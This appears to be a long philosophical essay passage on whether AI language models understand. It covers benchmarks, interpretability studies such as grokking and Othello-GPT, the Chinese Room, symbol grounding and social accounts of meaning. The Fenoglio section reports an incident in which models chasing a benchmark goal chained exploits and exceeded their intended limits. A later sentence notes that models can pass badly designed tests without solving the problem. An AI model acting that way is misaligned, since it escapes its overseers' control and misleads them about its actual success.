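The main practical difficulty with judging understanding by performance is that a good score can come from familiarity with the test. Even leading models adapt too closely to popular benchmarks and do worse when the questions change slightly. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the best answer to this worry. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. The release included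 a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof's construction is completely new.

In work released on 26 October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard for computers. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

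Nobody had written these proofs before, so no model could have memorised them. Computer checking also rules out that the arguments for the two October results merely sounded convincing. If a human mathematician had produced any one of these results, colleagues would have taken it as proof of a deep understanding of the field.

Accepting the performance view still leaves open how broad the ability is and which system has it. A proof answers one question, but Woodward's standard requires answers to many related ones, such as which assumptions the theorem could do without or where a slightly altered proof would fail. As for which system has the ability, Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model from a model with access to tools, and both from a larger system that may include several models and people. If a model proposes many arguments and a proof checker rejects the bad ones, the ability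 to produce correct proofs may belong to the model and checker together.

Dr Decode could accept all of these results as very strong evidence that the systems contain more than a table, but the evidence would still be indirect.

### Block's look-up table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to argue that no amount of good performance is sufficient for intelligence. The machine stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a person types something, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and replies with the next line. It would talk as well as the people who wrote the stored conversations, but Block thought that all the intelligence in its replies would be theirs.

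Block's machine is a harder case for the performance view than LOOK-UP, which fails as soon as someone asks about a time missing from its table. Block's machine has a good reply to anything a person could say within the length limit, including questions about the Moon, so testing it on unfamiliar questions wouldn't expose it.

The usual reply is that such a machine couldn't exist. Suppose a conversation has only 100 tokens, with only ten sensible options for each. There would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, but the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that holds a good conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, so performance is an excellent guide in practice.

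This reply is correct, but anyone who makes it concedes most of Block's point. Performance is then valuable as evidence that the system isn't a lookup table, which is a fact about its internal structure. Block's argument was about what intelligence is, so an imaginary machine is enough to make it.

A defender of the performance view could instead define understanding as the capacity to answer an open-ended range of questions with a limited memory. On this definition Block's machine doesn't understand, but performance is no longer all that matters, because the size of a system's memory isn't part of its behaviour. The result is a hybrid account, like an existing one that treats understanding as compression and sets requirements on both a system's representations and what it can do with them. Keeping a pure performance view requires accepting that Block's machine would understand. Few people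 find this attractive, though intuitions about an object too big for the universe may be unreliable.

The argument matters here because some critics think language models are more or less real versions of Block's machine. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes the disagreement as one about algorithms, over whether a model's behaviour comes partly from processing representations or entirely from memorisation and a kind of table look-up with some randomness added. This is a question about the inside of the model, which researchers can investigate.

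### The case for internal structure

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. It looks for internal mechanisms that make such connections and divides them into three tiers.

**Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. The evidence for it comes from features, such as one researchers found for eyes. That feature is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in ":)", and on code that draws an eye. These inputs have almost nothing in common on the surface, so counting which words tend to occur together would not group them.

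**State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and, in its more advanced form, tracks how those facts change. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to suggest legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from its training data. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different position, the model suggested moves that were legal only in that position.

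**Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. Beckmann and Queloz take their main example from a network that learned to add.

Such mechanisms are worth looking for because they support predictions about cases nobody has tried. A network could get a perfect score on a thousand sums by storing a table of a thousand answers. But if a researcher finds a general method for addition inside the network and shows that the network uses it, we have a reason to expect it to get a new sum right too.

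### How a network adds 50 and 80

Modular addition wraps round, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on such sums. It had a single layer and received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50.

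The researchers worked out the network's method from its weights and activations. The network represents numbers as rotations. If a full circle has 113 equal steps, then 50 steps followed by another 80 end at the same point as 17 steps, so adding rotations wraps the sum automatically. The network does this on five circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, each step is k times as large, and a number a corresponds to the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The five frequencies in the network they studied most closely were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

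The calculation has three stages:

1. The network converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles on each circle.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the standard identities cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) on each circle and adds up the results. The c with the highest total is its answer.

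A cosine can't be larger than 1, and it equals 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For 50 + 80, the angle in the last stage is wₖ(130 − c). If c is 17, the angle is wₖ × 113 = 2πk, which is k full turns, so all five cosines are 1. The table shows this answer and three others, with each circle weighted equally (the real network weights them somewhat unequally).

| Possible answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
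|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

One circle would not be enough. With a frequency of 1, the answer 18 would score 0.998, almost the same as 17. A higher frequency separates neighbouring numbers but places some others close together. On the circle with frequency 14, for example, the answer 25 also scores 0.998. Wrong answers that score high on one circle score low on another, so their totals stay low. The highest totals among the wrong answers are 2.6, for 33 and 1.

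Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this method by intervening on it. Its predictions got clearly worse when they removed any of the five frequencies from its output, and improved when they removed everything else, with the loss falling by 70%. The method also corresponds to ten directions in the activations in the middle of the network, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When they removed those directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

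### How the method replaced memorised answers

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the sums it hadn't trained on rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

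From the outside, grokking looks like a sudden insight. Nanda and colleagues tracked the changes inside the network by repeatedly testing two altered versions of it. They kept only the five frequencies in one version to measure how well the new method worked by itself. In the other, they removed only those frequencies to measure how much the network still relied on memorised answers.

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
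|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises answers and makes no use of the five frequencies | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It gradually builds the method and relies on it more for the training sums | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It removes the memorised answers | Rises to nearly 100% |

Weight decay, a penalty for large weights, drove the change. A general method can give all the right answers with smaller weights than a list of separate answers, so the penalty gradually pushes the network towards the general method. Without this or some similar penalty, the networks never grokked.

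Ability-based and model-based accounts differ on the middle period. For thousands of passes, the network was building the method while its answers to new sums were no better than before. On a model-based account, it was already gaining some understanding, while on an ability-based account it had gained none, unless one says that the memorised answers were hiding an ability it already had. That claim is not far-fetched, since people also fail to show what they know under the wrong conditions, but the hidden ability was discovered only by looking inside the network.

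Beckmann and Queloz argue that the finished network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It relies on true geometric facts, brings thousands of separate sums under one principle, and can apply that principle to new sums. This seems right as a description of the mechanism, but the new sums all came from the same table of 12,769. Someone who understood modular addition could also add 50 and 80 with a modulus of 114 and get 16, but the network has no way to take that problem as input. Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by calling the network's understanding crystallised, meaning that training fixed it in place, as opposed to fluid understanding, which can find a new principle when a new problem needs one.

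The same task also raises the question of which internal structures count as understanding. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that different training settings can lead networks to learn qualitatively different circuits for modular addition, so two networks could both score perfectly while using different methods. A model-based account needs a criterion for whether both understand addition. It is natural to count any general method and exclude a lookup table, but many methods fall between the two. Large language models often use general methods alongside cruder shortcuts.

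### When an internal state represents something

Saying that a network "represents" a number or a bridge may already assume too much. Machine learning researchers use the word for almost any internal state between input and output, so it means almost nothing. Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three: the state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

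Information has a standard mathematical measure. If X is the thing and R is the state, then

I(X, R) = H(X) − H(X | R)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Suppose that half of a set of texts are about a certain bridge, so that the uncertainty is 1 bit, and that a feature indicates correctly in 90% of cases whether a text is about it. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the feature carries about 0.53 bits of information. A good probe is evidence of this kind.

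However, nearly everything carries some information about nearly everything else, so carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. Yetman gives the example of a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory where it was printed. The map represents the streets because a traveller uses it to get around, but it doesn't represent the ink because nothing the traveller does depends on what it indicates about the ink. If the traveller used the map only to soak up spilled milk, it wouldn't represent the streets either.

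Yetman thinks a representation need not explain a system's success, though some philosophers require this. A traveller who always holds the map with north and south reversed will reliably get lost, but the map still represents the terrain. For Yetman, the system's behaviour must depend on the representation's content in a way that holds up when conditions change a little.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, makes a similar point about resemblance. A model's activations for colour words might be arranged like the colours themselves, with orange between red and yellow. This match can make the activations about colours if the model relies on it to do its task, but the match alone isn't enough. Williams regards it as an open empirical possibility that models trained only on text represent the world this way.

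Harding's third condition, that error must be possible, is the least obvious. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a freezing room is wrong because it is supposed to show the temperature. If it weren't supposed to show anything, its reading couldn't be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network that has to judge, among other things, whether two faces have the same expression. If the state that normally records "same" occurs for two different expressions, and the network then gives the wrong answer, it's natural to say that the state misrepresented the faces, and this misrepresentation explains the wrong answer.

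But this depends on a standard for what the state should do. According to *Use and usability* (2026), that standard can come from the task or from an assumption about the format in which the rest of the system can use information. If later parts of a system can use only what a linear decoder could extract, the errors that even the best linear decoder makes may count as misrepresentations. Without a standard from either source, a researcher has only correlations of varying strength.

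### When a representation is a belief

A belief is more than a representation of a thing, because it is about how things are and can be true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest that researchers look for a state with which a model marks sentences as true or false and which it uses when deciding what to write. They propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

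- accuracy: the state usually marks sentences correctly on subjects where the model should know the answer;
- coherence: it doesn't mark both a sentence and its denial as true, and it gives the same verdict when someone rephrases the sentence;
- uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic;
- use: the model relies on the state to produce its output.

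None of the four is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that other researchers trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were more than 80% accurate on sentences about common facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had detected some property other than truth that correlated with it in simple sentences.

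Coherence is too weak for a similar reason. A representation of "most Westerners believe this" could produce fairly consistent verdicts, and so could one of "this is true and easy to verify online". Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject, and it would be odd to deny that it had beliefs only because researchers found them hard to read.

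They suggest testing use by changing the state and looking for the mistakes that a false belief would cause. For example, a model should recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is some evidence that it was relying on the state as a belief. The test is harder to apply in general, because how a belief affects a model's answers depends on the model's aim. A model whose aim is to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs, but its answers will be very different from an honest model's.

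### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz use this feature as their main example of conceptual understanding, and it is a good test of the criteria.

The feature clearly carries information about the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on the bridge's name, on descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", on text about the bridge in different languages and on pictures of it. Only the Golden Gate Bridge produces its highest values, while similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco produce weak ones at most, so it is not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

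The evidence of use comes from steering. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude brought every conversation back to the bridge. Claude would normally say that it has no physical form, but when asked about it during steering, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature to generate its output.

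The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. As with other steering results, the change might only have made the model more likely to write about the bridge, and a value ten times the maximum never occurs in ordinary use. It would be more informative to replace this feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge, at normal strength, and then ask which city the bridge is in and what it crosses. If the answers changed to New York and the East River, they would match what the new feature is supposed to represent, as Yetman's conditions require. The experiments that exchanged France for China in the J-space were of this kind, and many of them worked.

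The case that the feature can be in error is weaker. Beckmann and Queloz note that the steered model misapplied the idea of the bridge to itself, but the researchers forced this mistake on it, and a thermometer heated with a match isn't wrong about the weather. Beckmann and Queloz also mention a more promising argument, that training selects internal states for their effects and so gives them functions. If the feature's function is to indicate the Golden Gate Bridge, then its full activation for anything else is an error. For example, the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon is also a red suspension bridge. If a photograph of it strongly activated the feature, and Claude then said that the picture showed San Francisco, the activation would be a misrepresentation that explained the wrong answer.

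There is therefore a good case that the feature represents the bridge, which further experiments could strengthen or weaken. But the feature can't be a belief, whatever the results. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes finding a concept, such as "cat", from finding a proposition, such as "the cat sat on the mat". "Golden Gate Bridge" isn't true or false, so accuracy and coherence don't apply to it. To believe that the bridge is in San Francisco, the model would need an internal state that connects the bridge to the city. That state would have to change when the model read that someone had moved the bridge, and lead the model to reject "the bridge is not in San Francisco".

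Some philosophers would ask for more. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world, including information, causal influence and a history of selection. But they think that having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, so that we can explain what a system does by what it wants and believes. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive on this point but not decisive.

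## The case that neither performance nor structure is enough

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about what understanding is, but a system that did well on the tests and had the right internal structure would satisfy them both. Some philosophers and linguists think such a system could still understand nothing. They differ over what it would lack: the physical powers of a brain, contact with the things its words stand for, a place in a community that holds speakers to what they say, or conscious experience.

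### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he didn't eat it, even though that isn't in the story. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) tested this claim by imagining himself doing the program's work.

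Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the three batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. His argument has three premises:

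1. In the room, Searle runs the same program as a computer that answers questions in Chinese.
2. He doesn't understand any Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. This applies to internal structure as much as to performance, because he could also carry out by hand any procedure that a researcher found inside the computer.

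Searle thinks that machines can understand, because he regards brains as machines. In his view, a computer running a program lacks the brain's causal power to produce intentionality, the property of being about something. Whether other materials could have this power is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. The missing power is therefore internal and physical rather than computational. Searle never identifies it further, so nobody can test a computer for it.

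### The systems and robot replies

The best-known reply is that Searle is one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. The whole system could understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

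Defenders of the reply say there would then be two systems in one man, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

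Searle's answer to the systems reply depends on the assumption that no part of a person can understand something that the person doesn't, which is less obvious than it sounds. If the memorised rules were for chess, with the moves written as numbers, Searle might beat strong players without knowing that he was playing a game. He could reply that winning is only performance. But his answer still assumes that if the man doesn't understand, the whole system doesn't either, even though he accuses the systems reply of assuming that the right program produces understanding.

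The intuition may also depend on picturing a small task. A language model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so a person doing one per second would need more than 4,000 years to produce a single token. Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, but our intuitions about what such a process could contain are weak evidence.

According to the robot reply, a computer that controlled a robot with a camera and limbs would understand, because it would be in contact with the world. Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese. He also points out that the reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough by itself. A defender can combine the two replies and say that the whole robot understands, and Searle's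 answer then has the same weakness as before.

Searle argues that even simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would not be enough for understanding. He imagines a man operating valves in a system of water pipes whose connections each correspond to a synapse, and concludes that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He accepts that he would attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but only until he learned that a program explained its behaviour.

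### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, is more hopeful about machines. His version of the difficulty begins with someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words. A codebreaker might manage it by relying on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks that learning Chinese as a first language in this way would be impossible, even with access to all of Chinese literature. The argument runs as follows:

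1. A symbol system handles its symbols purely by their shapes, which are arbitrary.
2. Its rules and definitions connect these symbols only to other symbols.
3. A symbol means something to the system itself only if something other than symbols connects it to what it stands for.

The symbols in such a system therefore have meaning only for the people who interpret them, as the words in a book do.

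Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. A system first copies the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, and these copies let it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features separate horses from things it might confuse with them, such as mules, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. He suggests neural networks could do this learning. Once the system has learned "horse" and "stripes" this way, it can define a zebra as a horse with stripes and recognise the first one it sees.

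Harnad's requirement is partly internal, because the system needs detectors for the objects its symbols refer to, and partly historical, because it must acquire them by interacting with those objects. He proposes testing whether the system can distinguish, identify and describe the objects as well as people can. He admits that passing this test would not guarantee subjective meaning.

The first premise doesn't fit a language model well. Training gives words with similar uses similar lists of numbers, so the model's activations are not arbitrary shapes. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the difficulty still arises, because a model trained only on text has no more access to horses than the dictionary's reader has.

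Models that also learn from images meet more of Harnad's requirement. They can pick out a horse in a photograph, and his zebra example implies that not every word needs its own link to the senses. But many of these models learn language before images, and Harnad thought meaning had to be built up from perception. He gives little reason why the order should matter if the finished system can do the same things.

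### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this kind of reasoning to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recounts their thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes one person's place. It manages small talk but fails when the other person asks for help fighting off a bear, because it has never encountered anything the words refer to.

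Bender and Koller's argument can be set out in three steps:

1. A language model learns only from form, the words as they appear in text.
2. Meaning connects form to something outside language, including what speakers intend to communicate.
3. Form alone doesn't reveal this connection.

They conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however large it becomes. It lacks the necessary history, because its training never paired words with the things or intentions they express.

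The bear example illustrates this poorly today. Unlike the octopus, a language model has learned from a great deal of writing about bears, so it can give sensible advice about them. The prediction that the deception would break down therefore fails, but Bender and Koller's claim about meaning doesn't depend on it. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, researchers in language processing split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

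#### Meaning as a network of concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 by rejecting the second premise. They argued that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice, prime numbers or quarks directly, and people learn what these words mean mostly through their connections to other words. A model can learn such connections from text.

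This works better for "prime number" than for words like "right". A model can learn from text that most people write with their right hand and that cars in France keep to the right, without learning which side that is. An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick suggests that this gap may be small. They gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid drawn with text characters. It then used other direction words correctly, even when they rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. The model had apparently already learned from text how the directions relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to match them to the grid. But the grid was also text, so Bender and Koller could say that the model had still not encountered a direction.

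#### Reference through training history

Another reply accepts that words must connect to the world but denies that each speaker must make that connection personally. People can refer to Napoleon without meeting him, because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to people who had met him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models may inherit reference in much the same way from the people who wrote their training texts. According to Chen and colleagues, critics reply that a proper connection needs sensory contact or an intention to communicate, and that language models have neither.

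Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to history, but they give training a larger role. They distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that only one, reference to things in the world, matters to this problem. They draw on philosophical theories on which a state's content depends on its causal history. On some of these theories, a state represents a thing if learning or natural selection preserved the state because it indicated that thing.

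They argue that training on human feedback can provide the right kind of history. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it only for matching text. But if raters who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia give the answer "Sydney" a low score, training favours internal states that lead to the true answer. A sceptic could reply that it favours states that indicate what the raters will approve of, which differs from the truth whenever the raters are wrong.

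Training on outcomes partly meets this objection. When a model is rewarded for writing a program that runs, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But this training connects the model to programs and tests, not to Australia, and a model can learn to pass a badly designed test without solving the problem.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model trained only on text can refer to the world, and that having images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A model that only learns to match captions with pictures may still lack the kind of history that reference requires. They add that being able to refer to something is not the same as understanding it.

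If history matters in this way, a system's present state can't reveal everything about what it understands. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex through many conversations. Conversations with a second, very similar Alex would have left the therapist in exactly the same internal state, but it has never met this second Alex. If it understands only the first Alex, examining its activations couldn't show which Alex it understands.

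### Meaning as a place in a practice

The idea that meaning lies in use can count against the performance view, although Wittgenstein's followers offer it in support. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) defines use as taking part in activities in which people correct one another and answer for what they say. It takes the details from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats language as a game of giving and asking for reasons.

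For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment. If a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, the customer can ask why. The pharmacist must then give a reason or withdraw the claim, and may face consequences if it was wrong. Brandom calls it scorekeeping when people track what others have committed themselves to and whether they were entitled to it. Fenoglio's argument, applied to understanding, has three steps:

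1. Words have meaning through their role in giving and assessing reasons.
2. To take part, a speaker must have a standing among others who can challenge its claims and hold it responsible for them.
3. In exchanges with language models, only people have this standing: they judge whether the output is correct, answer for acting on it and decide what weight it has.

Fenoglio concludes that a model can't understand what it writes, however capable it is, because it lacks something social that no behaviour can make up for. Even if a model reported its own internal states accurately, it would not be committing itself to the report in Brandom's sense.

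A richer internal model of the world wouldn't help either. Yann LeCun and others have proposed such models as a route to more intelligent systems. Fenoglio thinks this reverses the order of explanation, because on Brandom's view a state represents something only through its role in a practice of reasoning. Adding detail to a map makes it more useful to the people who read it, but doesn't make the map able to read. According to Fenoglio, producing the right pattern is also not the same as following a rule, because nothing about an isolated system settles which answer is correct. For example, when a network learns to add 50 and 80 and get 17, that answer is correct because people gave it the task of adding modulo 113.

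Fenoglio treats agents in the same way. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models pursuing a narrow benchmark goal chained exploits that nobody had foreseen and exceeded their intended limits. Because people had set the goal and the permissions and answered for the breach, Fenoglio sees the incident as a failure of containment, not a transfer of responsibility to the models.

This argument is convincing about responsibility but less so about understanding. A person can lose standing and still understand the language, as when a court refuses to hear their evidence or a whole community ignores what they say. Fenoglio could reply that such a person once took part in the practice and can still assess other people's reasons. But that reply makes a speaker's history or abilities matter more than its present standing, and models do find errors in arguments and withdraw claims when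 challenged.

Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the standing they lack. If they could, a change in the law might make a system understand when it previously understood nothing, even though its internal workings and abilities stayed the same. Anyone who finds this implausible has good reason to treat standing and understanding as separate.

### Whether understanding requires experience

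A different argument is that a system with no conscious experience can't understand, or at least can't understand everything that people do. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers once tended to dismiss this idea but that some now defend it. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Understanding some things requires imagining them or knowing what they are like.
2. Only a conscious being can do that.
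3. Language models are not conscious.

Someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times as large as the Earth seems to gain a deeper understanding, or perhaps a different kind, from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives another example. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the daughter hasn't experienced it, not that she has misunderstood the word. Likewise, truly understanding a grieving person may require some sense of what grief is like.

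On this view, understanding also requires experience, but the examples don't all support the same requirement. The examples about love and grief are persuasive because experience is a large part of what there is to understand about them. They give little reason to think that understanding modular addition requires any particular feeling. Comparing the Sun with a bowling ball might help mainly by making the proportions easier to reason about, and a system without experience could perhaps do that another way.

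Opponents also point out that people often feel they understand something when they don't, so the feeling is poor evidence of understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps a person can build a good internal model of love only by having been in love, but the understanding lies in the model. A machine might then acquire the same model in another way. Someone who thinks that knowing what love feels like is part of understanding it would reject this.

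The third premise, that models lack conscious experience, is also hard to establish because researchers have no widely accepted theory of such experience or way to measure it. Conscious experience may also be part of why the Chinese Room persuades people. A Chinese speaker reading a story has a very different experience from Searle matching shapes, and Chen and colleagues think this difference helps explain why people credit only the speaker with understanding.

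### What images, tools and outcomes change

Only Harnad's argument and Bender and Koller's depend on the system receiving nothing but symbols or text. Current models often receive images, use tools and learn from the results of their actions.

| Argument | What models would lack | Kind of thing | Effect of images, tools and training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The brain's causal powers | Internal and physical | None, since a camera only supplies more symbols |
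| Harnad | Learned links between words and what the senses detect | Internal and historical | Images supply some of these links |
| Bender and Koller | Training that connects words to something outside text | Historical | All three weaken the first premise |
| Fenoglio | Standing among people who give and assess reasons | Social | None, since people still set the goals and answer for the results |
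| Experience | Conscious experience | Experiential | No clear effect |

Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it. That failure is feedback from the world on the agent's use of the word "delete", which is the kind of connection between perception and action that sceptics asked for. But the feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers use the record for further training. The agent also has no physical stake in the result, since it can't hurt itself. As far as van Duijn and colleagues know, nobody has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the words involved.

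How much these limits matter depends on the subject. Files exist inside computers, and an agent that creates, moves and deletes them deals with them about as directly as a programmer does. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about virtual worlds, where a historical account requires contact with virtual objects. The same agent has no comparable contact with bears, so someone who accepts a historical requirement could reasonably say that it understands "file" but not "bear".

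## Whether models hold coherent world models or collections of shortcuts

One view is that language models have world models, internal structures that mirror how the parts of a domain depend on one another. The rival view is that they rely on a large collection of shortcuts, each of which works in some cases without reflecting how the domain fits together. These views are much easier to test than claims about a model's social standing or conscious experience, which experiments can do little to settle. Researchers have mostly tested them on small networks trained on one domain, such as a board game or a city's streets, because they can then compare the network with a complete description of that domain.

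### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Othello-GPT, which Beckmann and Queloz cite as a network that tracks a changing world, learned only from such lists. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, gave it eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. They did not tell it which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A copy trained without the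 quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The best linear probe got about a fifth of the squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers bring back information from earlier in the game. They then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, so the network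 can't have learned its responses to them from games it had seen.

The need for a more complex probe left room for doubt. Beckmann and Queloz compare the sceptic's argument to one about climate models. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, but a well-informed classifier could still find them in its output. Few people would conclude that the climate model understands jet streams.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The earlier probes had failed because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and no linear probe can combine two facts in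 this way. With the new labels, adding a single direction at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors.

The result extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and their internal features for it were very similar.

### How the network fills in its board

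Othello-GPT can't update the board after each move, as a person following the game would, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It has to compute the current board from the whole list of moves in only a few steps.

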